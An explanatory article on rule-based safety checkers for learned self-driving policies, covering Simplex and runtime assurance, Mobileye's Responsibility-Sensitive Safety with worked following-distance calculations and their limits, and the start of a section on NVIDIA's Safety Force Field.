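# Rule-based safety checkers on learned driving policies, and whether they fail independently

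## Why a learned driving policy is given a separate checker

A safety checker in an automated vehicle examines each action the main driving software proposes and accepts, alters or rejects it before the vehicle carries it out. Several developers now pair a checker with a learned policy, a neural network trained on driving data, or by trial and error in simulation, to propose the car's trajectory or commands. The checker usually applies a few explicit rules about distance, speed and braking. The best-known rule sets are Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) and NVIDIA's Safety Force Field. Engineers can read and test such rules one at a time, which they cannot do with the millions or billions of weights in a network. How much protection a checker gives depends on what it shares with the policy, especially whether both get their information about the road from the same source.

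### From sensor data to steering command

Suppose a car approaches a stopped van on a city street. Its cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) deliver raw data many times a second. Perception software uses the data to estimate which objects are nearby, their positions, speeds and classes, and the free space between them. This estimate is called the perception output. A prediction step then estimates what each object will do next. The van will probably stay where it is, but a cyclist beside it may pull out.

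*Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) divides the next stage, planning, into choosing a behaviour such as a lane change, computing a trajectory that avoids obstacles, and working out the steering, throttle and brake inputs that follow the trajectory. The checker tests the planner's proposal against its rules before the actuators receive it. If the proposal fails, the checker either substitutes a milder command or hands over to a fallback, which is a simpler controller or manoeuvre that often ends in a stop.

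The checker also needs a picture of the road. In *An Open, Transparent, technology neutral Industry-driven Approach to Safety*, a set of slides from Intel and Mobileye, Weast describes an open-source RSS library that sits downstream of the car's perception and world modelling. The library extracts a reduced world model from theirs, identifies the relevant situations, checks each one and restricts the commands that go to the actuators. It therefore applies its own rules to objects supplied by the car's ordinary perception. This is an example of shared perception, in which the policy and checker rely on the same perception output or on the same network that produces it.

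The policies discussed so far are neural planners, which receive a list of objects. An end-to-end policy uses a single network to turn raw sensor data into a trajectory or command. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing such systems, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company's earlier modular software was easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult", as reported in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, a 10-billion-parameter model, produces trajectories from video, together with a written trace of its reasoning. It does not run in the car; developers use it as a teacher from which they derive smaller models, according to IT-Online's *Nvidia’s Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle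 development* (2026).

An end-to-end policy can turn camera images into a trajectory without producing a list of objects, but a rule about following distance requires the distance to the vehicle ahead. Developers therefore have to obtain the objects some other way, for example by making the network output them too. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model in which an encoder fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and embeddings (learned numerical summaries). A decoder then generates forecasts of other road users, trajectories for the car, and signals for validating those trajectories. The onboard software mirrors this structure, and a separate layer verifies each trajectory. By this description, the same model produces both the trajectory and at least some of the information for checking it.

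The other option is a second software stack. IT-Online's *At 140 years old, Mercedes-Benz unveils Nvidia-powered S-Class* (2026) reports that the new S-Class will run NVIDIA's end-to-end software and a classical stack in parallel, with the classical stack keeping the vehicle within safe boundaries. The article lists redundant computers, a mix of sensor types and diverse software as separate provisions, so a second stack does not necessarily come with a second set of sensors.

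### Why engineers do not simply verify the network

Verifying a system means showing that it meets its requirements, but nobody has written down the requirements for a driving network. Chow, Richmond and colleagues observe in *Certified Control* that developers use machine learning for perception because they have no compact statement of which input should give which output. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner make the same point about automated driving in general, saying that the requirements are implicit in the training data.

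Even when a requirement is clear, it is difficult to prove that a neural network meets it. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) notes that checking even simple properties of a neural network is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently as the network grows. Where researchers have succeeded, they have covered only small sets of inputs. Four years later, *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) still describes formal methods as unable to scale to the large networks in current driving software. It also cites work in which a change to one pixel, too slight for a person to notice, drastically altered a network's output.

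Showing by road testing alone that a learned policy is as safe as a human driver would take hundreds of millions of miles. If fatal crashes happen at a rate *r* per mile, the chance of driving *N* miles without one is e^(−*rN*), which falls below 5 per cent only when *N* reaches about 3/*r*. At the human rate of roughly one death per 100 million miles, that is about 300 million miles; Chow and colleagues cite 275 million for 95 per cent confidence. When they wrote, Waymo had covered 20 million miles. By August 2026 it had passed 200 million, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), which is much closer to the number needed. But Waymo continually retrains its models, so the miles are not all evidence about one fixed system. A newcomer has far fewer miles. NVIDIA argues, in Motor1's *Comment prouver qu'une voiture autonome est sûre ?*, that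 no test fleet could practicably demonstrate a rate of one critical event per tens of millions of hours by road driving alone.

Small programs can be verified, though even this takes a lot of work. Chow and colleagues report that the verified operating-system kernel seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code and needed about 200,000 lines of hand-written proof, or 25 to 30 person-years of work. A team could consider doing this for a short set of driving rules. This is the practical reason to keep the trusted base small. The trusted base is the part of a system on which safety depends, so everything outside it can fail without causing harm.

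### Simplex, runtime assurance and doer/checker

The idea of a separate checker is older than learned driving policies. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described it in his 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes Sha's Simplex architecture as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

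*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct and have a fast one that they cannot verify. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, delete or change any item. A verified routine then checks the order in one pass, and a timer limits how long the fast program may take. If the fast program finishes late or gets the order wrong, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, because checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it.

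Control systems rarely allow such a clean test, because nobody can say at each instant which steering command is correct. Simplex therefore checks only whether the simple controller could still recover the system after the command, and rejects the command if there is doubt. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex, highly optimised normal flight controller and a second controller that uses control laws from the older 747. The aircraft should stay within the limits that the second controller can handle. Sha requires that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part meets its deadlines and works correctly under every fault the designers have assumed.

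Aviation engineers developed the pattern further under the name runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with a case from May 2016. A student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The main controller was the pilot, and the safety system needed no model of how the pilot made decisions. For the same reason, this kind of system can be used with a neural network as the main controller.

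In their formal account, the main controller issues a desired command *u*_des, and the assurance mechanism outputs an actual command *u*_act that stays as close to *u*_des as safety permits. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no rule at this moment. The safe set contains only those states in the constraint set from which the controller can keep obeying the rules indefinitely. A car travelling at 100 miles per hour towards a wall two feet away is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because it would need about 125 metres to stop when braking at 8 m/s².

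A separate assurance mechanism has a considerable advantage for a learned policy because, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, it does not become harder to verify when the main controller grows more complex, and engineers need not verify it again each time the controller changes. They add that the mechanism should increase confidence in a system but does not replace the need for some confidence in the main controller.

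Designers of automated cars adopted the scheme, often calling it doer/checker, with the policy as the doer. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces its development from Simplex to filters that check whether a car's planned trajectory risks a collision, stays within road boundaries and has a feasible fallback. In Weast's slides, the doer is an "AI-based planner", and the RSS checker checks whether the proposed action is safe and whether the car is already in danger. In *Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles*, Forrai, Neelgundmath and colleagues give three fallbacks for a car: making an emergency stop in its lane, moving to the emergency lane and stopping there, or driving slowly along the emergency lane to the nearest garage. The choice of fallback matters because, as Törngren and colleagues note, stopping in the left lane of a motorway or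 in a tunnel can itself be dangerous.

Not every current checker is simple in Sha's sense. Waymo describes its validation layer as independent and as a hard backstop that enforces physical limits and traffic laws, but also as an "AI-based safety system" that uses reinforcement learning. Such a layer may have better judgement, but the argument that a checker is easy to verify applies to it only partly. Waymo's vice president of onboard software told Axios that pure end-to-end systems do not meet the company's safety bar at its scale of operation. Axios remarks that the standards Waymo recommends also favour a company with its head start, and that the debate remains open.

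### What the checker can stop

The safety envelope is the set of states or commands that the checker's rules permit at a given moment. A narrow envelope is easy to compute but makes the car drive too cautiously, and widening it usually requires more complicated rules. Coverage is the share of the policy's unsafe proposals that the checker stops. If a policy makes 100 unsafe proposals and the checker lets 10 through, coverage is 90 per cent. Coverage depends on the mix of mistakes the policy makes, because it can be high for one kind of mistake and close to zero for another.

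Perception can miss a real object or report a ghost, an object that does not exist. A miss can lead the checker to approve a trajectory that ends in a collision, while a ghost can trigger hard braking on an empty road. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. Chow and colleagues show this with lidar in snow, where a simple checker that ignores scattered reflections may overlook a motorcycle, and one that reacts to them may brake for snowflakes.

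### Diversity and independence

Developers commonly defend a checker by pointing out that it works differently from the policy. This is diversity, a difference in design, method or input that should keep two components from failing on the same occasions. Independence is the statistical property that the checker is no more likely to fail when the policy fails than at other times. Engineers can establish diversity by reading the design documents, but they can only estimate independence from failures or argue for it by ruling out each common cause. Multiplying two small failure probabilities to get a tiny one is valid only if the failures are independent.

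Törngren and colleagues state that diversity does not guarantee better safety or availability. They note that aviation software guidance discourages reliance on several independently written versions of a program because the benefit is very hard to quantify. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, summarises Sha's related conclusion that a simple and dependable core is what improves reliability, however much diversity surrounds it.

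ISO 26262, the classical safety standard for road vehicles, assumes that faults arise independently of the traffic situation. A wire is no more likely to break beside a school than on an empty road. But Törngren and colleagues point out that a detector's limits show up in particular situations, and that these are often the dangerous ones. A pedestrian in dark clothing at night, for example, is hard to detect and also more likely to be hit. If the policy and the checker have similar limits, they will tend to fail in the same situations.

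Bansal and colleagues use "independent" in a weaker sense, calling two functions independent when neither receives the other's output, directly or through other functions. Lane detection and obstacle detection meet this definition even though they use the same sensors. The definition is useful for tracing how an error spreads through software, but it doesn't establish whether low sun can cause both functions to fail at once.

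### What policy and checker can share

A common-cause failure occurs when a single cause defeats two or more safeguards. One can arise at any stage from sensing the road to applying the brakes.

| Layer | What the two may share | How one cause can defeat both |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The same cameras, radar or lidar | Fog or glare removes an object from both inputs |
| Perception | One object list, or one network that produces it | A miss affects the plan and the check alike |
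| Prediction | One forecast of other road users' movements | Both rely on a cyclist riding straight on, and she turns |
| Assumptions about other drivers | The same values for braking, acceleration and reaction time | The car ahead brakes harder than either allows for |
| Computer | Processor, memory or operating system | A crash or an overload stops both |
| Power supply | One electrical circuit | A loss of voltage shuts both down |

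The assumptions about other drivers are easy to overlook because they are numbers in a settings file. Weast compares a 2018 Porsche 911 GT3, which stops in 30.7 metres from about 100 km/h, with a 1996 Honda Civic, which needs 43.9 metres. If a policy and a checker are both built on the assumption that the car ahead brakes like the Civic, both will leave too little room behind the Porsche, even if their code is very different.

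Of the system's layers, engineers know best how to duplicate computers and power supplies. Higher layers are harder to separate. Törngren and colleagues want the supervising channel to have its own additional sensors, but their design also lets the main channel send it information about nearby objects and their expected intentions, and both channels use the same brakes and steering. Their table of responsibilities assigns the detection of nearly every source of danger on the road to one channel or the other. It assigns common-cause faults to neither, leaving only good practice at design time to address them.

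Simplex was designed on the assumption that the controller was the least reliable component. Chow and colleagues argue that in a car, interpreting sensor data is harder and more error-prone than control, yet a standard Simplex design provides a safety counterpart only for the controller. The system therefore depends on perception that no one has verified. They count RSS among the systems with this weakness. It can intervene exactly when it should if it uses the car's full perception, but that perception is too complex to verify. Safety standards prohibit a safety layer from using unverifiable output from machine learning, according to Bansal and colleagues, who try to show that some exceptions are harmless.

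A checker that applies its own rules to the policy's object list can still stop the policy from following a lorry too closely. But if the lorry is missing from the list, the checker will approve the same trajectory because the road appears clear. How much such a checker helps therefore depends on how many of the policy's dangerous proposals come from bad planning and how many from perception errors, which may be hard to tell apart in an end-to-end policy.

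## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: the distance rule and its proof

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety gives a formula for how closely a car may follow the vehicle ahead, and applies the same reasoning to lane changes, junctions and pedestrians. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it for Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance systems, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, which they revised in October 2018. They aim for a car that never causes a collision and leaves enough room for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. They concede that no car can be guaranteed to avoid every crash, since a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot stop another vehicle from swerving into it.

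The word "responsibility" comes from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Courts decide what is reasonable case by case after an accident, whereas RSS defines it numerically in advance.

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors also wanted an alternative to proving safety by miles driven. They argue that the public will expect machines to be a thousand times safer than human drivers. They estimate that demonstrating this would take roughly 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would restart the count. A proof about driving rules still holds after a software update, as long as the car follows the rules.

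### The five rules

RSS formalises five rules that most drivers would recognise:

1. Stay far enough back that you never run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on your right of way if another driver fails to yield.
4. Take extra care where something blocks your view.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

The third rule covers, for example, a car stuck in the middle of a junction after its light has turned red. A driver approaching on green has priority but must still brake if there is room to stop. On limited visibility, Mobileye's *RSS Explained* (2019) says that a driver need not expect pedestrians to jump out on a main road but should on a street near a school. The last rule permits some illegal manoeuvres. According to Mobileye's *Paving the way toward safer roads for all*, the car may cross a solid line to avoid a collision,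 but it may not cause a different collision because that one looks less severe.

### The minimum following distance

The first rule has the simplest mathematics, and the other rules reuse its method. Imagine the worst case that a following driver should reasonably prepare for. The front car brakes as hard as anyone expects it to. The rear car happens to be accelerating at that moment, takes some time to react, and then brakes only as hard as RSS obliges it to. The safe distance is the smallest gap that still keeps the cars apart once both have stopped:

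*d*_min = *v*_r ρ + ½ *a*_max,accel ρ² + (*v*_r + ρ *a*_max,accel)² / (2 *a*_min,brake) − *v*_f² / (2 *a*_max,brake)

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The right-hand column of the table gives values for a worked example at 72 km/h.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *v*_r | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s |
| *v*_f | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Response time before the rear car starts to brake | 0.5 s |
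| *a*_max,accel | Hardest acceleration of the rear car during the response time | 3 m/s² |
| *a*_min,brake | Weakest braking the rear car may then apply | 4 m/s² |
| *a*_max,brake | Hardest braking expected of the front car | 8 m/s² |

During the response time the rear car covers 10 m at its original speed and another 0.4 m because it is accelerating. It is then travelling at 21.5 m/s and needs 57.8 m to stop at 4 m/s². The front car stops in 25 m. The safe distance is therefore 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43.2 m. This is a gap of 2.2 seconds, close to the two or three seconds that driving instructors recommend.

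The required distance is sensitive to the assumptions. With a response time of one second, it rises to 62.6 m. If the rear car can guarantee braking at 6 m/s², it falls to 23.9 m. If the rear car assumes no limit on the front car's braking, it has to allow for the front car stopping instantly and stay 68.2 m away.

Oncoming traffic needs much more room because the other car's stopping distance adds to the required gap instead of reducing it. Two cars approaching head-on in the same lane at 20 m/s, with the same response time, acceleration and minimum braking, would need a gap of about 136 m. In the full rule, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect the car on the wrong side to brake harder than the car in its correct lane.

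### Sideways distance and the dangerous situation

RSS measures positions along and across the lane, so that a bend in the road does not look like a sideways movement. The lateral rule uses the same reasoning as the following distance. Each car might drift towards the other during the response time, at a sideways acceleration of up to *a*, before it brakes sideways at a rate of at least *b*. If it is already moving towards the other car at speed *u*, it covers

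*s*(*u*) = *u*ρ + ½ *a*ρ² + (*u* + ρ*a*)² / (2*b*)

The safe lateral distance is a small margin μ plus the sum of *s*(*u*) for the two cars, with a negative sum replaced by zero. The margin is there because no car holds a perfectly straight line. If a car drifts by less than the margin and then returns, the drift does not count as sideways movement.

If *a* and *b* are both 1 m/s² and the response time is again half a second, two cars driving straight ahead side by side need half a metre between them plus the margin. If one drifts towards the other at 0.5 m/s, they need 1.1 m plus the margin.

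Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways at once. A lorry alongside in the next lane is much closer than the safe following distance, but this does not matter as long as the sideways gap is wide enough. RSS therefore defines a situation as dangerous only when both gaps are unsafe, and the proper response depends on which gap became unsafe last.

When one car follows another in a lane, the sideways gap is already too small, so the situation becomes dangerous when the following gap falls below the safe distance. During the response time, the rear car may do anything except accelerate harder than *a*_max,accel. After that, it must brake at *a*_min,brake or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and it must not set off again while the situation is dangerous. The front car must not brake harder than *a*_max,brake.

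When cars are side by side, the danger begins when the sideways gap closes, and whichever car is moving towards the other must stop moving closer. A driver who cuts in recklessly is therefore responsible for removing the last safe gap, and the car behind has not broken the rule on following distance. If the driver keeps cutting in, the fifth rule requires the other car to brake or steer away, provided that this would not endanger anyone else.

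### Why the rear car never hits the front car

The proof is by induction and is easiest to follow for a single lane in which no car reverses. The proper response forbids the rear car to start in a dangerous situation, so it sets off only when the gap is safe. If the gap then stays above the safe distance, the cars cannot collide.

Suppose instead that the gap shrinks until it is about to become unsafe. The rear car then begins its proper response. The safe distance is calculated so that the rear car can stop without touching the front car, even if the front car brakes at *a*_max,brake and the rear car accelerates throughout its response time. The response therefore ends either with a safe gap or with the rear car at a standstill, and a stationary car waits until the gap is safe before it moves off. In both cases, the rear car is next driving with a safe gap, so the same argument applies again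 for the rest of the journey.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed the proof to rule out what they call butterfly effects, in which a seemingly harmless action leads much later to a crash that is the car's own fault. The proof does not require predicting the whole journey. In runtime assurance terms, the distance rule describes a safe set, and a computer can test whether the car is in that set with a few multiplications.

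Adding the sideways rule extends the argument to roads with several lanes. If every driver on such a road always made the proper response, there would be no collisions, an outcome the paper calls utopia. Human drivers on real roads don't follow these rules, so only the weaker result about the car's own conduct applies there.

The induction also depends on starting from a safe gap. If another vehicle first appears at 20 m when the formula requires 43 m, the rear car may be unable to stop in time even if it responds perfectly. This can happen when another driver cuts in or when perception software detects a vehicle late.

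### From the proof to a runtime check

On a busy road, a checker may have to assess dozens of vehicles in a fraction of a second. RSS makes this manageable by comparing the automated car with each of the others separately. Each comparison limits the car's acceleration, and the strictest limit applies. The table shows this for a car travelling at 20 m/s, using the values from the worked cases.

| Other vehicle, also at 20 m/s | Result of the comparison | Limit on the automated car |
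|---|---|---|
| Car 40 m ahead in the same lane | Too close, since the rule requires 43.2 m | After the response time, brake at 4 m/s² or harder |
| Van 10 m ahead in the next lane, 1.5 m to the side | Sideways gap is wide enough | None |
| Car 15 m behind in the same lane | Too close, but the car behind must respond | Brake no harder than 8 m/s² |

If the learned policy proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s², the checker has to replace the command with braking of between 4 and 8 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions so that these limits are always compatible. They point out that a slightly different rule, requiring a car to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind, could require braking and acceleration at once. The checker would then have to consider all the vehicles together, which takes far more computation and a different proof.

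At junctions the cars' routes cross, but each comparison still produces limits along the automated car's own route. If the car cannot tell which way another vehicle will turn, it must meet the limits for every route that vehicle could take. RSS thus replaces much of the usual prediction with worst-case assumptions.

Intel's open-source C++ library *ad-rss-lib*, which Gassmann, Oboril and colleagues presented in 2019, implements the scheme. As the previous section described, it sits downstream of perception. According to Weast's slides announcing the library, it covers only a subset of the rules: those for traffic in the same and opposite directions, lateral conflicts on multi-lane roads, and intersections. The list omits limited visibility and evasive manoeuvres, which are harder to reduce to a comparison between two vehicles.

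Researchers can try the library in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Its documentation describes two components. An RSS sensor uses the library to extract situations, check them and work out a response with limits on acceleration. If the user has switched it on, a restrictor then applies the response to the steering, throttle and brake commands. The sensor gets its data about the world from the simulation server, so the rules use the simulator's own record of where everything is. A good result in this setup is therefore evidence about the rules and the driving policy, but not about perception.

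On a real car, whoever builds RSS into a larger system usually has to supply the equivalent data, according to the documentation for a companion package, Intel's *C++ library for integrating Responsibility Sensitive Safety (RSS) with automated driving maps*. Mobileye's 2019 article describes RSS as a separate layer from "artificial intelligence-based decision-makers". The rules and the code are separate from a learned policy, but the library does not determine whether the road information they use is also separate.

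### What the proof guarantees

RSS guarantees that the car's planning will not cause a collision if the car has correct information about the positions and speeds of the vehicles around it, other road users stay within the assumed limits, and the car begins braking within the response time and achieves at least *a*_min,brake. Its computers and brakes must also work. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assign broken hardware and software bugs to functional safety, the subject of ISO 26262, and limit RSS to what they call nominal safety, which is whether the car makes safe decisions when everything is working.

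A car that meets all these conditions may still hit someone. In the 2017 paper's example, a pedestrian waits at a crossing with a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may assume that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement, so it can drive at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS. The company answers the objection that such rules avoid blame instead of accidents by saying that RSS never lets a car cause a collision just because it has the right of way. The fifth rule also requires the car to avoid crashes that other people start, but this only helps when a safe escape exists.

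On its safety methodology page, Mobileye sets its driving policy a target of zero failures, or an infinite average time between them. Whether the policy meets that target depends on what counts as a failure. The company argues that perception errors are matters of fact, because anyone can see whether there was a car ahead, whereas two careful people may disagree about whether it was safer to yield at a junction. It therefore wants regulators to define what risk is reasonable and what counts as a failure of driving policy. Under such a definition, a crash caused by the front car braking harder than the agreed limit would not count against the policy. Zero failures would then mean full compliance with the rules, and the number of crashes would depend on how often real traffic departs from the assumptions behind them.

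### Friction, slopes and brakes

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined how well those assumptions hold under ordinary physics. Intel funded the study and employed Weast, so the reported problems are more persuasive than they would be from a hostile reviewer.

The formula compares only the places where the two cars stop, so it can allow a gap that leads to a collision before then. The original proof assumes that the front car has the stronger brakes, and the problem appears when the rear car does. Swapping the braking figures in the worked case, so that the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at no more than 4 m/s², gives a safe distance of zero. But the rear car is still accelerating while the front car slows down, and it gains 2.4 m before their speeds match. If the gap were any smaller than that, the rear car would hit the front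 car, even though its calculated stopping point is further back. Koopman and colleagues correct this by also calculating the gap lost up to the moment of equal speed and using the larger of the two distances.

Knowing what numbers to put into the formula is much harder. A car's braking depends on the friction between its tyres and the road, and a downhill slope reduces it because the car presses less firmly on the surface and gravity pulls it downhill. If *k* is the coefficient of friction and θ the angle of the slope, the maximum deceleration going downhill is *g*(*k* cos θ − sin θ), where *g* is 9.8 m/s². With *k* at 0.7, a reasonable figure for a good road, a car can brake at 6.9 m/s² on the flat and 5.9 m/s² down a 10 per cent slope. On ice, with *k* at 0.1, it cannot slow down on that slope at all, so no following distance is enough. The formula divides by the rear car's braking rate,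 so the safe distance grows without limit as that rate approaches zero.

Bends also reduce the braking available, because the tyres use part of their grip to turn the car. At 20 m/s on a curve with a radius of 100 m, turning requires 4 m/s² of sideways acceleration. If the tyres can provide 5 m/s² in total, only 3 m/s² remains for braking, and the safe distance in the worked case increases from 43 to 62 m.

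Braking performance also varies. Koopman and colleagues say the rear car might brake less well than expected because its brakes are overheated, worn or wet from a puddle. The front car might brake better than expected because its owner has fitted better tyres or brakes, or because its driver can press the pedal harder. Grip can differ even between two cars on the same road. In snow, the front car may brake on a cleared track while the rear car, slightly to one side, brakes on ice. The front car can also swerve at the last moment and reveal a much slower vehicle that is already too close.

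Assuming the worst about everything would deal with most of this, but it would require gaps that no passenger would accept on a dry road in summer. The study calculates safe distances for two cars at 25 m/s with a response time of half a second. If the rear car can brake at 0.6 *g* or more and the front car at no more than 1 *g*, the distance is 40.5 m. If the rear car may be able to brake at only 0.05 *g* and the front car's braking has no upper limit, the distance is 727 m.

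Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the car's operating conditions into many small regions, such as dry and level motorway at a steady speed, or a hill with patches of ice. Engineers can then prove RSS for the worst case within each region, and the car switches between regions as conditions change. For example, it might become more cautious before a bridge in near-freezing weather, even if it has detected no ice, or slow right down when a ball rolls into the street. They acknowledge that uncertainty remains, now about whether the car has chosen the right region. If the car mistakes ice for wet tarmac, it will rely on a proof that doesn't cover the road it is on.

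### Who sets the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They agree that a rear car cannot determine how hard the front car can brake, and that the proof fails if the front car exceeds the assumed limit. A very high limit would cover nearly every vehicle but would make the automated car drive so defensively that it disrupted traffic. They conclude that regulators should set reasonable values, which would differ for wet or icy roads and for human and robotic drivers. In their view, society rather than one manufacturer should decide how much risk to accept to keep traffic flowing.

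This is a good answer to the question of who should choose, but a regulation cannot change how hard other cars can brake. Of the two cars Weast compared, the Porsche brakes at roughly 12 m/s² and the old Honda Civic at a little over 8 m/s². Both exceed the 8 m/s² used in the worked case. If the Porsche made a full emergency stop, a car following at exactly 43.2 m that then braked at only 4 m/s² would hit it at about 29 km/h. On a dry road, however, the rear car would probably brake much harder than its guaranteed minimum, and at 8 m/s² it would stop about 20 m short of the Porsche. RSS assumes the worst about several things at once, so a breach of one assumption usually leads to a crash only when the other conditions are close to the worst assumed, as when the rear car is on ice.

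According to Mobileye's RSS product page, the China ITS Industry Alliance has approved a standard that uses RSS as the basis for minimum safe distance, dangerous situations and proper response. The main international standards effort is IEEE 2846, which IEEE (2022) published in April 2022. For a set of scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that developers must consider in their safety models, but it does not prescribe RSS. According to IEEE's working-group page, the standard does not cover perception and prediction errors and does not guarantee that the overall system is safe. A companion document, IEEE 3321, which IEEE (2025) published in April 2025, offers ways to find values or ranges for the assumptions. Choosing and defending a value for *a*_max,brake is therefore still largely up to the developer.

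Work on the standard continues, but its original sponsor no longer has a leading role. IEEE (2022) reported in June 2022 that Weast had stepped down after chairing the working group for more than two years, and that Francesca Favaro of Waymo had replaced him. In its status report for May 2026, IEEE (2026) announced an amendment, 2846a, which adds scenarios and types of road user. The approved draft was already on sale, and the formal version was due that summer. The report lists eight voting members, including Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nvidia, but not Intel or Mobileye.

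### RSS in Mobileye's current systems

Mobileye now uses RSS alongside learned components. Its *Compound AI* (2025) describes a combination of end-to-end learning and purpose-built parts. Its *Driving the physical AI evolution*, a page online in August 2026, lists "mathematical safety models" and a "learned driving policy" among the ingredients. In slides for investors, Mobileye classes RSS with the analytic calculations that engineers build into the system rather than leave the network to learn, and credits it with separating correct from incorrect behaviour.

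Mobileye also no longer presents the absence of planning errors as sufficient. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) require the whole system to go at least as long between failures as human drivers do. They also require it to eliminate unreasonable risk, with the manufacturer open about which risks it considers unreasonable. At the CES trade show in January 2025, Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, distinguished four types of error and gave a remedy for each, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"* (2025). Mobileye uses RSS for planning errors, such as misreading what another driver intends to do, and redundant sensing for objects that perception misses.

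## NVIDIA's Safety Force Field

The Safety Force Field (SFF) is NVIDIA's counterpart to RSS. It calculates the space each road user would need to stop and restricts the car's controls before any two of those spaces overlap. NVIDIA announced it in March 2019 as part of its automated-vehicle software (NVIDIA, 2019). *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) derives it from the single principle that every road user should begin a safe stop, or do something at least as good, before it is too late. The same four NVIDIA engineers give formal definitions in a patent application, *Safety Procedure Analysis for Obstacle Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019).

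In *DRIVE Labs*, Ng calls SFF an "independent supervisor" that vetoes and corrects unsafe controls from the main driving system, which may be a person or software. "Independent" here means that SFF is a separate piece of software, not that it has its own view of the road.

### Safety procedures and claimed sets

SFF assumes that every road user has a safety procedure, which is a set of ways to come to a stop. In the simplest version for a car, the driver holds the current direction and brakes at any rate between a required minimum and a physical maximum. At motorway speeds, the car follows its lane instead, first lining up with the road if it is in the middle of a lane change. Pedestrians can turn suddenly, so their procedure may be to run in any direction as fast as they can. Each procedure must bring the road user to a full stop in a finite time, according to Criticality Metrics' online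 reference page *Safety Potential (SP)*.

The claimed set contains every point in space and time that a road user might occupy while carrying out the procedure. On a graph with distance on the horizontal axis and time on the vertical axis, a wall is a vertical strip because it never moves. A braking car traces a curve that steepens as the car slows and becomes vertical when it stops. The weakest and hardest permitted braking give two such curves, and the claimed set is the area between them, widened by the length of the car. Adding a second dimension of space for steering turns the area into a volume. Faster cars have longer claimed sets because they need more room to stop.

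NVIDIA's DriveWorks development kit lets engineers choose the procedure. By default, the car holds its steering angle and stops, but engineers can have the software assume that it continues straight ahead instead. The choice matters on a bend, because a car that needs 50 m to stop on a curve with a radius of 100 m would end up about 12 m outside the curve if it went straight. Its claimed set would then cross several lanes outside its planned path.

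### Two cars at 20 m/s

The two cars in the RSS example both travel at 20 m/s. The rear car brakes at 4 m/s² or harder, and the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². With no delay, the rear car may need up to 50 m to stop, while the front car may stop in as little as 25 m. Their claimed sets therefore overlap when the gap is less than 25 m.

If the gap is 20 m, the front car could come to rest 45 m ahead of the rear car's current position. The rear car, braking at 4 m/s², would reach that point after 3.4 seconds, still moving at 6.3 m/s. The cars' claimed sets already overlap, even though both may be driving normally.

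Nistér and his co-authors leave reaction time out of the basic constraint and make each road user responsible for acting early enough. If the rear car travels at constant speed for half a second before it brakes, it covers another 10 m, which raises the required gap to 35 m. The patent application reaches the same figure by considering everywhere the front car could have gone since the sensors last observed it. Even if the front car has been braking at 8 m/s² for the whole half second, it will stop at least 25 m beyond its last observed position.

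RSS requires 43.2 m in the same situation. The extra 8.2 m comes entirely from its assumption that the rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during the delay. The two models therefore require the same distance for one car following another under the same assumptions.

### From overlap to a limit on the controls

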